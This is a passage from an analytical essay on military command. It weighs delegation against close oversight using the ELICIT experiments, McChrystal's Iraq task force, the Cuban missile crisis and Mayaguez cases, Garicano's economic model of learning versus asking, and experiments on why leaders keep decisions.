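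### Experiments with hierarchies and edge groups

Alberts and Hayes rely on an experiment by Harold Leavitt and Homa Bahrami, in which small groups solved a puzzle that required a piece of information from each member. Groups with a boss solved it fastest. Groups whose members sat in a circle, with no boss, had better morale and learned faster when the task changed. Alberts and Hayes argue that an organization no longer has to choose between these advantages, because a modern network can let every member communicate with all the others. The experiment did not test that, since each member of the circle could communicate with only some of the others.

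ELICIT, an online game, came closer. Seventeen players act as intelligence analysts and try to work out who will attack what, where, and when in a fictional terrorist plot. The game has 68 short clues. Each player gets two at the start, another after five minutes and a last one after ten, and no player can solve the plot from their own clues alone. Players can send a clue to someone else or post it on a shared page. The International C2 Institute's *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust*, which gives the game its name, says researchers can have the software free if they run both hierarchical and edge groups and share their results with the Defense Department program that published *Power to the Edge*.

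In *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, Leweling and Nissen (2007) ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students, all with military or government experience. In the hierarchy, one leader supervised four team leaders, each with three analysts. One team worked on "who", another on "what", and so on. Each team could use only its own shared page, while the leader could see all four. In the edge organization, nobody was in charge and everyone could use every page. Under both structures, every player could submit an answer, and overall about 90 percent did. Two of the four groups played twice under each structure, one began and ended as an edge organization, and one was always a hierarchy.

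Edge players answered about nine minutes faster on average than players in the hierarchy, in sessions that lasted up to 65 minutes. They scored 0.47 against 0.33 on a speed scale where 0 is the slowest answer in any session and higher is faster. Accuracy barely differed, at 0.69 against 0.66, and the gap could easily be due to chance. When one group switched from edge to hierarchy, its members took about 22 minutes longer than in the previous session, though they later recovered.

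The edge players' speed advantage appeared mostly in the half of the sessions where players could also send each other "postcards" every ten minutes or so with their current theory of the plot. Edge players could write to anyone, but players in the hierarchy could write only to their immediate superior or subordinates. Edge players finished about 14 minutes sooner in the sessions with postcards, while the two kinds of group were almost equally fast in the rest. The comparison is rough, because different people played the sessions without postcards, and the students in the hierarchy in those sessions had special operations or intelligence backgrounds. Still, it suggests that the hierarchy lost time when its members had to discuss their interpretations through the chain of command, and lost little when they only exchanged facts. Postcards also made answers more accurate.

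There are other reasons for caution. In the hierarchy, ordinary players earned individual credit only if their leader answered correctly and quickly, so unlike edge players, they had a reason to spend time informing a leader. More importantly for decentralized command, players in both conditions could answer without asking permission. Leweling and Nissen changed who could communicate and who could see which information, but they did not compare juniors who had to wait for approval with juniors who could act without it. No superior watched the players and overrode them.

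The players may not have behaved like two different kinds of organization, either. In *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, Stanton, Walker and Sorensen took ELICIT data from seven sites, including Singapore, Portugal and West Point. They used the message logs to work out who had communicated with whom, then placed each group in Alberts and Hayes's cube. Hierarchies and edge groups landed in the same part of it. Both had star-shaped networks, with information flowing to a central point, and at five of the seven sites the edge groups were closer to a star than the hierarchies were. Stanton and colleagues attribute this to the task, which has one fixed answer and rewards gathering the clues in one place. They would like to see a task with no fixed end, in which teams have to keep adapting, and a battle is much closer to that than ELICIT is.

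Free communication can even make a group worse at some problems. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems*, which reports an experiment with 1,620 people, argues that a central member can help a group search for new solutions by acting as a bottleneck. People at the edges of the network then influence one another less and keep trying different ideas. Platoon leaders who share the same picture might likewise all accept the same mistaken reading of it.

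Alberts later made the case more modestly. AFCEA reports that he told an audience edge command was harder to achieve than other kinds but not simply better, and that there was "no one-size-fits-all solution". A NATO research group later tested the related idea that forces should be able to change how they command as circumstances change. Its case studies and simulations largely supported that idea, which gives commanders as much reason to centralize at some times as to delegate at others.

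### McChrystal's task force in Iraq

The best-known practical example is the special operations task force that General Stanley McChrystal led against al-Qaeda in Iraq. He commanded the Joint Special Operations Command from 2003 to 2008 and described the experience in *Team of Teams* (2015), written with three co-authors. When he arrived, the raiding teams were excellent, but they shared little with each other or with the intelligence agencies. A team might capture documents and telephones that could lead to the next target, only for the material to sit in bags waiting for an analyst.

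McChrystal made a daily video conference the center of the task force's work. It lasted up to two hours, covered current operations and intelligence, and eventually connected about 7,000 people, including staff from civilian agencies in Washington. Junior members could hear senior leaders reason aloud about priorities, so they learned the leaders' intent as well as the facts. He also exchanged people between units and sent some of his best officers to other agencies as liaisons, because he thought teams would share more with people they knew.

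McChrystal separately changed how operations were approved. Subordinates had been waking him at night to authorize strikes, and he came to think that he seldom knew anything that improved the decision. He let people further down decide on many operations that would previously have come to him, as long as their actions served the mission and were neither illegal nor immoral. He kept watching and called this approach "eyes on, hands off". According to the book, the task force had gone from ten raids a month to 18 by 2004. By 2006 it was carrying out 300 a month, with only small increases in people and money.

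Other accounts are better evidence that raids increased than of why they increased. In *Task Force Black* (2010), the British journalist Mark Urban also describes a great rise in the pace of raids, from the perspective of the British special forces who worked with the Americans. Richard Shultz agrees with much of McChrystal's explanation in a 2016 study for the Joint Special Operations University, but he relied heavily on interviews with the task force's own leaders.

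Several things changed in those two years. The task force obtained more surveillance aircraft and better ways of tracing telephones. Analysts began working beside the raiders and examining captured material within hours, so one raid could produce the target for another the same night. The teams had more practice, and the growing insurgency gave them more people to pursue. Each of these changes could have increased the number of raids even if McChrystal had kept approving them, though he could hardly have reviewed 300 a month carefully. The number of raids also does not measure their results or show that each decision was as good as before, and violence in Iraq grew worse during 2006.

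His troops were also unusually suited to delegation. *Understanding Command and Control* warns that sharing decision rights very widely would not work for most military missions, but it names special forces as an exception. They are small and highly capable, and they plan and rehearse together in detail. An ordinary infantry brigade would not gain these qualities by copying the video conference.

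By McChrystal's own account, he delegated because he believed he was losing to a faster enemy, not because communications had improved. People already had much of the shared information and were still waking him for approval until he told them to stop. He argues that sharing made it safe to delegate, because subordinates who knew the wider situation were less likely to act against it. AMREL's *Origin of Network-centric Warfare*, a blog post by an equipment maker, adds that his article *It Takes a Network* credits the idea of organizing as a network to al-Qaeda, which had done so first, and not to the Pentagon's long debate.

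Other commanders with similar equipment made the opposite choice, including the general whom Sowers watched in Baghdad in 2006. To show that the technology itself causes delegation, researchers would need to find that units given live information leave more decisions to junior leaders even when their commanders did not set out to delegate. McChrystal's task force is not evidence of this, because he insisted on delegation and replaced the old rule about approvals himself.

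## The case that close oversight is often right

McChrystal watched his subordinates closely but seldom intervened, and Singer wanted other generals to show the same restraint. Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, a study for the US National Defense University, argues that Americans now value such restraint too much. He thinks leaders, historians and pundits grossly exaggerate how often civilian leaders micromanage military operations and how much harm it does. As a result, he argues, presidents hesitate to supervise the operations they start, and officers learn to keep them at a distance.

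### Two arguments for oversight

Lamb first reviews civilian oversight of American operations since the Second World War. He concludes that too little oversight explains the poor results better than micromanagement does, and was "more injurious by far". He also reconsiders two episodes that are well known as warnings against interference. During the intervention in Somalia, 18 American soldiers died after a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, White House staff secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. Lamb considers both clear cases of insufficient oversight that were mistaken for micromanagement because of poor analysis.

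Iran-Contra fits Lamb's classification easily, since President Reagan said he had not known where the money went. Somalia is more open to dispute. The best-known complaint about Washington's role is that Defense Secretary Les Aspin turned down a request for tanks from his commander there, a decision from above about a military detail. A defender of Lamb could reply that Aspin would have sent the tanks if he had followed the operation more closely. The same event can be described as too much oversight or too little, which is a weakness in any count of this kind. After a failure, someone can nearly always find a question that leaders should have asked, so "too little oversight" will seem to explain many disasters.

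Lamb's second argument, which does not depend on the count, is that nobody can lead well under the strict division many people in the Pentagon favor, in which civilians set broad goals and leave military leaders to supervise the operations. A leader who is responsible for a result has to check whether subordinates are achieving it, and sometimes has to correct them in detail. Lamb gives examples of leaders who strongly condemn micromanagement but practice it anyway, because good leadership occasionally requires it. He uses the word for any detailed oversight, whether helpful or harmful.

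Lamb applies this to generals as well as presidents. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some American brigades found tactics that plainly worked. Senior commanders seem to have been reluctant to impose those tactics on other brigades, which Lamb blames on an exaggerated fear of micromanagement. He cites the Army's own study of brigades in Iraq, which concluded that the Army had failed to spread the successful tactics. A general with several brigades can compare them, whereas a brigade commander mostly sees his own district.

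Lamb also repeats advice from an Army War College study that officers should not assume a request for information is an attempt at control. Hagenbeck's experience during Operation Anaconda supports this, since regular reports were enough to quiet the distant staffs.

### Lamb's rule for intervention

Lamb accepts that the professionalism of American forces justifies a general preference for decentralized decisions. He thinks senior leaders should step in only when a subordinate's decisions or behavior put the mission's success at risk, not whenever they disagree. They should override the subordinate only when convinced that their "broader field of vision" gives them an insight that people further down the chain lack. Harmful micromanagement, by contrast, is based on the leader's own past experience or on some cognitive bias.

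The brigadier general in Baghdad who radioed a special operations captain about where to put individual soldiers fails this test. The drone let him see the raid from above, but Lamb means the knowledge that comes with wider responsibilities. Nothing in Singer's account suggests that the general's other duties had taught him where a soldier should stand during that raid. He was probably relying on his years in the field, which Lamb considers a bad reason to intervene. The order would have passed if the general had known, for instance, that another unit was about to fire on the same street.

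An order from the Cuban missile crisis shows how close oversight can be right. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. Early on 25 October the destroyer *Gearing* intercepted a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*. Washington told the Navy not to "stop or harass" it. According to a Navy log in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a collection of declassified records, leaders decided not to push matters because the Soviets had "backed off".

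To the captain of the *Gearing*, the tanker was a Soviet ship sailing toward Cuba. He could not see that the ships suspected of carrying weapons had already turned around, or know what Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were writing to each other. Admiral Horacio Rivero, who commanded the amphibious force during the crisis, later defended the close control on these grounds, saying that only people around the president understood the signals passing between the two leaders. Kennedy had kept the right to choose which ships to board, so he was not taking a decision away from the captain, but he kept it for the same reason Lamb gives for overriding a subordinate.

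### Rare acts with far-reaching effects

The case for deciding centrally is strongest when an act is rare and irreversible and has effects far beyond the scene. A leader can give rare decisions proper attention without neglecting everything else. Waiting is especially valuable before an irreversible act, because a commander who holds off sinking a ship can usually still sink it later. And when most of the harm would fall elsewhere, the person on the spot may be unable to see it and has less reason to take it into account.

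Suppose that asking headquarters lowers the chance of a serious mistake from 2 percent to 1 percent. That reduction is worth a long delay if the mistake could start a nuclear war, but almost no delay if the mistake would be breaking down the wrong door. A platoon leader makes many decisions of the second kind each day, so this argument justifies central control of very few decisions.

Vice Admiral Alfred Ward, who commanded the ships around Cuba, later said that everything his force did had political effects, and that it could have started a world war by sinking a Soviet ship. The name of the operation also mattered. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *25 years after blink* (1987), an announced blockade would have been "an irrevocable act" to which the Soviets would have had to respond. Kennedy called it a quarantine, which left more room for interpretation, although the ships would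 have done the same things under either name.

In the familiar story, Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, directed the ships from Washington until the Soviets gave way at the last moment. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* traces the popular image of the crisis to early writings about a heroic president and his brother. It also describes the later influence of insiders' memoirs and of *Essence of Decision* (1971), a bestseller by the political scientist Graham Allison. Allison wrote that political leaders repeatedly gave local commanders direct orders about operational details.

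Naval records and the later testimony of officers contradict him. Orders went down the ordinary chain of command, from McNamara through the Navy's chief in Washington and its Atlantic commander, Admiral Robert Dennison, to Ward. Dennison said the White House never called him during the operation. On 26 October, sailors from two destroyers boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter. Kennedy had chosen the ship, but the boarding party followed a standard Navy manual. People in the White House could listen by radio but did not speak.

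The political scientist Stephen Saideman (2017) distinguishes the discretion superiors grant from the oversight they keep, and notes that people tend to confuse the two. Kennedy closely oversaw the *Marucla* boarding but gave the two captains wide discretion over how to carry it out. He reserved only the decision whether to board, and did not use the radio to take over the rest. The episode supports Lamb's case for oversight but is poor evidence for directing subordinates in detail.

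The story of a last-minute retreat is also doubtful. According to a CIA report of 25 October, the Soviet ships changed course around noon on 23 October, a day before the quarantine took effect. American leaders learned of it only on the 24th. Because Khrushchev had already decided not to challenge the quarantine, nobody found out how well Kennedy's arrangements would have worked if a Soviet captain had refused to stop. The operation was also slow enough that a destroyer could follow a freighter for hours while officials in Washington decided what to do, which would have been impossible in an air battle.

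Historians disagree even about when and why McNamara quarreled with Admiral George Anderson, the Navy's chief, in the Navy's operations room. The National Security Archive dates the quarrel to the evening of 23 October and says the two argued over whether the Navy should follow its usual procedures and try to board, or even attack, ships that did not cooperate. Others date it to the 24th and blame it mainly on two strong-willed men losing their tempers. Another admiral remembered McNamara demanding that ships reach positions they could not have reached in time even at full speed. Such demands fail Lamb's rule, because McNamara knew less than the admirals about ships, though he knew more about the purpose of the quarantine.

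Kennedy's control of the hunt for Soviet submarines shows the limits of a president's wider view. On 23 October he called the Pentagon to forbid the Navy from using depth charges to force submarines to the surface. After talking to McNamara, he allowed practice charges, which were loud but unlikely to damage a submarine. He was right to worry about this detail, and his close oversight reduced the danger. But he did not know the most important fact about that danger, that each of the submarines near the quarantine line carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The National Security Archive, which records this, attributes the escape from disaster to "luck and restraint".

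### The Mayaguez

On 12 May 1975, soldiers of Cambodia's new Khmer Rouge government seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, and its crew of 39. The ship soon anchored off Koh Tang, a small island about 30 miles from the mainland. President Gerald Ford ordered American aircraft to stop boats from reaching or leaving the island because he feared the Cambodians would take the crew ashore as hostages.

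On the evening of 13 May, Washington time, a pilot reported what looked like a group of "Caucasians" on the bow of a boat near the mainland port of Kompong Som. The White House's *Cambodia* (1975), a file on the seizure, includes transcripts of the telephone calls that followed. A general at the Defense Department asked Brent Scowcroft, the deputy national security adviser, for presidential approval to disable the boat. When Scowcroft asked whether he needed it, the general said that the identity of the people on board was now in question. Within six minutes, Scowcroft had spoken to Ford and relayed his decision to disable the boat without sinking it.

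The pilot was not sure he could do that. The National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on defense and foreign policy, met at 10:40 that night while the boat was still moving. The council's minutes, *NSC Meeting, 5/13/1975 (evening)* (1975), record Secretary of State Henry Kissinger complaining that "we are debating with the pilot". He thought it would have been better to hit anything that left the island. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was more worried about American aircraft killing Americans than about the Cambodians gaining hostages. General David Jones, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, remarked that communications were now so good that Washington could make the decisions. Ford allowed the aircraft to use tear gas or other methods but ordered them not to attack the boat.

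The crew of the *Mayaguez* was on the boat. If the pilot had carried out the original order without asking, he might have killed the people he was trying to rescue. This is the best evidence for central control in the episode, because only the president could decide to accept a hostage crisis to spare the crew. But Ford changed his own order because the pilot had held fire and reported something nobody in Washington could see.

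The assault that followed went much worse. On the morning of 15 May, Cambodian time, Marines flew from Thailand to attack the island of Koh Tang. *Abandon Ship* (Hughes, 2016) recounts that their commander expected 18 to 20 irregulars. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that 150 to 200 soldiers with mortars, machine guns and rocket launchers might be there, but the estimate never reached him. The defenders shot down three of the first eight helicopters and badly damaged the other five. The crew was not on the island, and the Cambodians released them that morning. HistoryNet's review of a book by Lamb on the crisis puts the American dead at 41, more than the number of people rescued. A helicopter accident during the preparations killed 23 of the 41.

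The author Ralph Wetterhahn, whom Hughes quotes, calls the fight on Koh Tang "micromanaged" from the president's office. Much evidence supports him. Ford approved attacks on individual boats, and the military's *After Action Report: US Military Operations, SS Mayaguez and Kaoh Tang Island* records that an aircraft sank the first patrol boat eight minutes after he authorized the attack. Cabinet members discussed how Marines would climb down from their helicopters. They also hurried the assault, although a Defense Department paper had favored waiting until at least 16 May, when the Marines could have flown from an aircraft carrier close to the island instead of from a base 190 nautical miles away.

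Hughes also blames the leaders in Washington more than the troops, but mostly for things they failed to do. The council never determined how strong the defenders were or where the crew was, even after the CIA director reported that at least some of the crew had apparently reached the mainland. The State Department's only diplomatic effort was a message sent through China, and the council did not discuss signs that the Cambodians might soon give up the ship. A transport pilot in the operation later said he had believed, from what another pilot had seen, that the crew was no longer on Koh Tang, although this was "not so clear back in Washington".

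On these points, Hughes's account supports Lamb's argument more than Wetterhahn's, since closer questioning might have stopped or delayed the attack. The timing of the assault fits Lamb's argument less well. Kissinger admitted that waiting 48 hours was better militarily, but he worried about what might happen in the meantime at home and abroad. He said he was thinking "not of Cambodia, but of Korea and of the Soviet Union". No Marine officer in Thailand had such a broad view of world politics, so Washington's haste arguably meets Lamb's condition for overriding a subordinate. But that broader view did not make up for Washington's poor knowledge of the island, and its haste left the Marines with less time to plan and less air support.

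### Who has the wider view

Most of Lamb's historical evidence is about presidents and other civilians supervising the armed forces, whereas Singer's is about generals supervising captains. Both can be right, because presidents may have watched their wars too little while generals watched individual raids too much. A president also knows things that soldiers don't, such as what an ally or an enemy has said in private. A general has had much the same training as the captain he is watching, so he is more likely to offer a second opinion than a missing fact. Lamb's example of the brigades in Iraq does come from inside the military, but it is about choosing tactics for a whole army over months, not taking over a raid in progress.

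Lamb's rule also relies on the judgment of the person it is meant to restrain. It allows leaders to override subordinates when they are convinced that they see more, and live video easily convinces them. A digital map had the same effect on Franks in 2003, when he had the widest view of anyone but wrongly thought units of V Corps were idle. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, call situational understanding the rarest of all characteristics of command. They complain that mission command begins with a bias toward decentralizing and gives officers no tools for deciding where control should lie. Lamb's rule improves on that, but a leader can apply it sincerely and still get the answer wrong.

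A stricter version would require the superior to name the fact the subordinate lacks. On a working network, the superior could then often pass on that fact and leave the decision to the subordinate. If Franks had radioed that he saw no enemy near V Corps, the commanders there could have told him about the irregulars they were fighting. The general in Baghdad could have told the captain what the drone showed and let him place his own soldiers. An order would still be necessary when the fact is too secret to share, when there is no time to explain it, or when the subordinate has heard it and still intends to do something disastrous. Kennedy, for example, could not brief every destroyer captain on his exchanges with Khrushchev.

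## Communication costs, overload and the level at which decisions are made

In one economic theory, the same network can move decisions down by making it easier for junior leaders to solve problems themselves, or up by making it easier for them to ask a superior. A junior leader who meets a difficult problem must either know how to solve it, which takes training and information, or ask someone who does, which takes up a superior's time. The economist Luis Garicano built a theory of hierarchy on this choice in 2000. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested it on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014).

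A longer working paper under the same title, by Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), opens with two jobs that technology changed in opposite ways. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide even matters of war and peace, because asking the government at home took too long. Ambassadors can now ask easily and rarely make major decisions. Nurses, by contrast, now diagnose and treat many complaints that once required a physician, because they can get the necessary information themselves.

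### Learning or asking

In Garicano's theory, each worker faces a steady stream of problems, ranked from the most common to the rarest on a scale from 0 to 1. The worker learns to solve every problem from 0 up to some point z and refers the rest to a manager, who can solve them all. Workers learn the common problems first because learning one prevents more referrals than learning a rare problem that takes the same effort. Economists call this management by exception. A platoon leader, for example, would learn how to clear an ordinary building and call the battalion about a building that might hold chemical weapons.

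How much the worker should learn depends on four quantities:

- a is the cost of learning the whole range of problems, so learning up to z costs a·z.
- h is the share of a manager's time that one worker would use by referring every problem.
- f(z) is how often the problem at point z comes up, and F(z) is the share of all problems that lie below z. The worker therefore refers a share of 1 − F(z).
- c is what a manager costs per unit of time, which includes the manager's pay and the cost of the manager's own learning.

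The organization's cost for each worker, apart from the worker's wage, is the cost of learning plus the cost of the manager's help:

a·z + h·(1 − F(z))·c

If the worker learns slightly more, the first part rises at the rate a. The second part falls at the rate h·f(z)·c, because the worker no longer asks about the problem at z. While the next problem is common, the saving is larger than the cost, so the worker should learn it. Problems become rarer further along the scale, and the worker should stop where the two are equal:

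a = h·f(z)·c

If asking becomes easier, h falls and learning stops being worthwhile at a more common problem, so the worker learns less and asks more. If learning becomes easier, a falls and learning remains worthwhile for rarer problems, so the worker keeps more decisions.

As an example, let f(z) = 2(1 − z), so problems become steadily rarer along the scale and almost never occur at its end. The worker refers a share (1 − z)² of problems. Let a be 0.2 and c be 1. If h is 0.5, the condition becomes 0.2 = 0.5 × 2(1 − z), so z is 0.8 and the worker refers 0.2², or 4 percent, of problems. The table gives the results for other costs.

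| Cost of learning (a) | Cost of asking (h) | Range the worker learns (z) | Share of problems referred | Workers per manager | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4% | 50 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 25% | 20 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 64% | 12.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 6.25% | 80 | 0.09 |

From the first row to the third, the cost of asking falls by three quarters and the worker refers sixteen times as many problems. The last row keeps the second row's cost of asking but halves the cost of learning, and referrals drop from 25 percent to 6.25 percent. The exact figures depend on how quickly problems become rarer, but whatever that rate, lowering the cost of asking centralizes decisions and lowering the cost of learning decentralizes them.

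The table also shows that centralizing can be efficient. The cost per worker falls from 0.18 to 0.12 as more decisions go to managers, because the organization saves more on learning than it spends on extra managers. This supports the case for close oversight. If a better radio makes it easier to draw on a battalion commander's knowledge, it may be sensible to do so more often. Singer's objections therefore have to rest on drawbacks that the theory leaves out, such as time spent waiting for answers and the practice that lieutenants lose.

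A chat channel between a platoon and its headquarters lowers h, the cost of communicating, and so does live video, because the commander can see much of the problem without the lieutenant describing it. A map of neighboring platoons lowers a, the cost of acquiring knowledge, because it shows the lieutenant what used to be known only at headquarters. AI could lower either cost. Singer was mostly writing about equipment that made superiors easier to reach, while Cebrowski and Garstka had in mind equipment that kept juniors informed. According to the theory, each side was right about the equipment it described. But armies usually buy both kinds together, and the theory alone does not determine which effect will be larger.

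The theory simplifies by treating every question as equally hard to refer to a superior. Drone video makes it much easier to consult a general about a truck's position, but hardly helps him judge a sheikh's tone of voice. A network is therefore likely to move decisions that depend on what a camera can see up to higher commanders, while many others stay at the level where they were. The theory also assumes that a manager can solve any problem once asked, but a general often can't when he is judging a fight he is not in.

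### Evidence from factories

In the summer of 2006, 51 interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees, and 45 percent agreed to talk. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers. Bloom and colleagues used about 950 of these firms, in the United States and seven European countries, because they could match each one to a market research company's records of its technology.

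To measure a plant manager's autonomy, interviewers asked how much the manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing. For ordinary workers, they asked who set the pace of work and who allocated tasks. Workers mostly decided both in only about 8 percent of plants.

The study used two of the technologies as indicators of how easily employees could get knowledge for themselves. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software brings a company's records of production, orders, stocks and finance together in one system, so a plant manager whose supplier has a fire can quickly see which customers' orders are at risk. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing software helps production workers solve technical problems themselves. Intranets, measured by the leased data lines connecting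 a company's sites, indicated how easily employees could ask others for answers.

Plant managers had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy at firms with ERP, and almost exactly that much less at firms with intranets. Both figures are adjusted for country, industry, size, education and the number of computers. A firm with both technologies would show almost no net difference, so anyone who treated "connectivity" as one thing might conclude that it had no effect. The number of computers per employee, the measure used in many earlier studies, had no clear relationship with autonomy.

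Workers with design and manufacturing software were about 10 percentage points more likely to control their own pace and tasks. Their plant managers also had about 28 percent more people reporting directly to them, as expected if workers needed less help. Only about 3 percent of the firms used this software. Intranets were associated with less autonomy for workers too, but the difference could be due to chance.

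These relationships are modest. Bloom and colleagues estimate that increasing ERP use by 60 percent, roughly the gap between Europe and the United States in spending on such technology, would increase plant managers' autonomy by about 0.04 of a standard deviation. They consider this effect substantial, though, because matching it would take a 38 percent increase in the share of college graduates.

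Companies that already delegated a lot may have been more likely to buy ERP. To check this, the economists looked for influences on technology use that were unrelated to how a firm made decisions. For ERP, they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company, SAP, started, because firms closer to it were more likely to use ERP. For intranets, they used the price of leased lines, which was higher in some countries because of how governments regulated telephone companies. Industries that relied on such lines had fewer of them in those countries. The two comparisons again linked ERP with more autonomy and intranets with less. But the ERP comparison used only 161 firms and gave an effect roughly ten times as large as the simple comparison, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. The intranet result was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant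 when the economists tested both technologies together.

Intranets were associated with less autonomy and ERP with more, which also counts against two other explanations. If networks mainly helped separate units coordinate with each other, as advocates of network-centric warfare expected, intranets should have been associated with more autonomy. If technology mainly gave headquarters better information and so removed a reason to delegate, as Jensen and Meckling's argument would suggest, ERP should have been associated with less.

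The result for ERP is especially relevant to the dispute about live feeds because ERP informs superiors as well as plant managers. In a separate survey of 431 German and Polish firms, IT managers thought ERP improved information for top and middle managers about equally. Headquarters could therefore see more of what was happening in the plants, yet plant managers had more authority. Giving superiors more information does not always centralize decisions, at least when their subordinates get the same information.

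However, factories are a poor model for combat. A plant manager can usually wait a few days for permission to hire someone, and headquarters in 2006 was not watching the assembly line on live video. The survey recorded who had authority, so it would not have detected managers who kept asking for approval they did not need. It also did not measure the quality of decisions. In combat, the enemy tries to create problems that nobody has learned to solve, so a lieutenant cannot assume that common problems will stay the same. The study supports the two directions the theory predicts, but it does not show how large either effect would be in combat.

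### A leader with limited time

In Garicano's theory, an organization that refers more problems upward hires more managers. In its worked example, the number of managers rises from one for every 50 workers to one for every 12.5. A battalion, however, has only one commander, and although he has a staff, many of the decisions he has reserved for himself have to reach him personally.

The mathematics of waiting lines shows what can happen to a leader who cannot hire more copies of himself. Let μ be the number of decisions he can make in an hour and λ the number of problems that reach him in an hour. In the simplest model, problems arrive at random, the time each one needs also varies at random, and the leader takes them in order. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from a problem's arrival to a decision is:

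1/(μ − λ) hours

Suppose that 20 problems an hour arise among a commander's subordinates and that he needs ten minutes on average to judge each one, so he can deal with six an hour (μ = 6). If his subordinates refer 4 percent, he gets 0.8 problems an hour and each takes about 12 minutes on average, including the ten he spends judging it. If they refer 25 percent, he gets five an hour, and the average time rises to one hour. If they refer 64 percent, he gets 12.8 an hour but can still deal with only six. He is overloaded, and the backlog grows by 6.8 problems an hour. After three hours, about 20 problems are waiting, and a subordinate who asks a question then will wait more than three hours for the answer.

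The delay grows slowly at first and then very fast. At five problems an hour, the leader is busy about 83 percent of the time and may feel he is coping well. But one extra problem every two hours would double the average delay from one hour to two. Problems also tend to come in bunches, since one ambush can cause several units to call at once, and bunching makes delays longer than the formula gives. However, the formula describes a long-run average, and a short fight may be over before a long line forms.

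The example assumes that the leader takes just as long to judge a problem however easy it is to ask him. That is reasonable if a new radio saves only the time spent getting through to him, but live video might also help him understand the problem faster. Suppose that his judging time fell in proportion to the communication cost, from ten minutes when h is 0.2 to six and a quarter minutes when h is 0.125. He could then make 9.6 decisions an hour, but 12.8 problems would reach him. The backlog would still grow by 3.2 an hour, because in this example the number of questions rises faster than the time spent on each one falls.

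A sensible organization would prevent this. When other people are waiting, each minute of the leader's time costs more than his salary because it also delays everyone else in line, and c should include that delay. If c doubles from 1 to 2 while h stays at 0.125, the condition a = h·f(z)·c gives a referral share of 16 percent instead of 64. The leader would then receive 3.2 problems an hour, and each would get a decision in about 21 minutes on average. Better information for subordinates also helps. When h is 0.2, halving the cost of learning shortens the average time to a decision from an hour to about 13 minutes.

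Subordinates may not consider how their requests delay others. A lieutenant who asks for approval considers how long he will have to wait, but he has little reason to think about the captain behind him in line, who will now wait longer too. He may also expect less blame for a bad decision if the battalion commander approved it. It is therefore mostly up to the leader to limit the requests that reach him, by delegating decisions and refusing to take them back.

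### Why leaders keep decisions

A leader who is short of time has good reason to delegate, but many people seem to value authority beyond what it earns them. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied this in *The Lure of Authority*, using a laboratory game. A boss and a subordinate had to choose one of several projects that looked identical, though one was best for the boss and another was best for the subordinate. Each player could pay to try to find out what the projects were worth, and paying more raised the chance of success. Before either of them started looking, the boss could hand the right to choose to the subordinate or keep it, and a boss who kept it could ignore the subordinate's recommendation.

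Delegating the decision made the subordinate search harder, since nobody could then overrule the subordinate's choice. In some versions of the game, the subordinate's favorite project also paid the boss fairly well, so a boss who cared only about money should have delegated. Bosses did so in only about 40 percent of these cases. Their estimates of how hard subordinates would search were quite accurate, and by those estimates delegating would have earned them more in a clear majority of cases.

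Fehr and colleagues think the bosses disliked being overruled. Some bosses who delegated found out which project they preferred and then saw the subordinate choose a different one, while others found out nothing. Both groups earned the same amount from the subordinate's favorite project, but those who knew they had been overruled were less likely to delegate in the next round. In another version, a boss who delegated could not find out what the projects were worth and so could not be overruled. Bosses delegated significantly more often in that version, even though they gained less by it.

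This finding suggests a way that live video could discourage delegation without making a commander any better informed. A commander who delegates without watching usually learns only the result, but one who watches will see when the captain chooses a different door than he would have, and may regret delegating the choice. This is an inference, since the experiment involved no video, but commanders who follow McChrystal's "eyes on, hands off" approach have to put up with this experience.

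Authority also changed how hard the players worked. Those who had it spent more on searching than was profitable and did not learn to spend less as the game went on. Between 30 and 50 percent of subordinates, depending on the version of the game, did not search at all, although a small effort cost very little and was nearly always worthwhile. The general who watched a compound for two hours may have felt the same urge to know everything about a decision that was his to make. Junior leaders who expect to be overruled may stop trying, as the idle subordinates did, though most subordinates in the game kept searching.

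These results do not show whether people value authority itself or only misjudge the odds and dislike risk. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to separate these motives. Participants stated the minimum effort another person would have to commit to before they would let that person make a decision for them. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it away should have been equally attractive. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and payments. The same participants later priced both gambles with no decision attached to either. Someone who cared only about the money would have priced them equally. Most participants put a higher price on the gamble that had come with giving the decision away, which means they had been willing to accept a worse gamble to decide for themselves.

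The players in these experiments were not officers. Armies train their leaders to delegate and can reward those who do, but officers also answer for people's lives, which gives them a stronger reason to hold on to decisions than the players had. The players also made one decision at a time, with nobody else waiting. The experiments therefore show that people are reluctant to delegate even when they face no blame and little pressure, but they did not test whether people would stay reluctant as a backlog grew.

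### Overload in Vietnam

The American war in Vietnam is the best-known case of a command system overloaded with information. In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld argues that American headquarters demanded so much information, and had such good means of collecting it, that they could not digest it all, a condition he called "information pathology". More communication did not end their uncertainty, because each answer gave them more to analyze and more to ask about.

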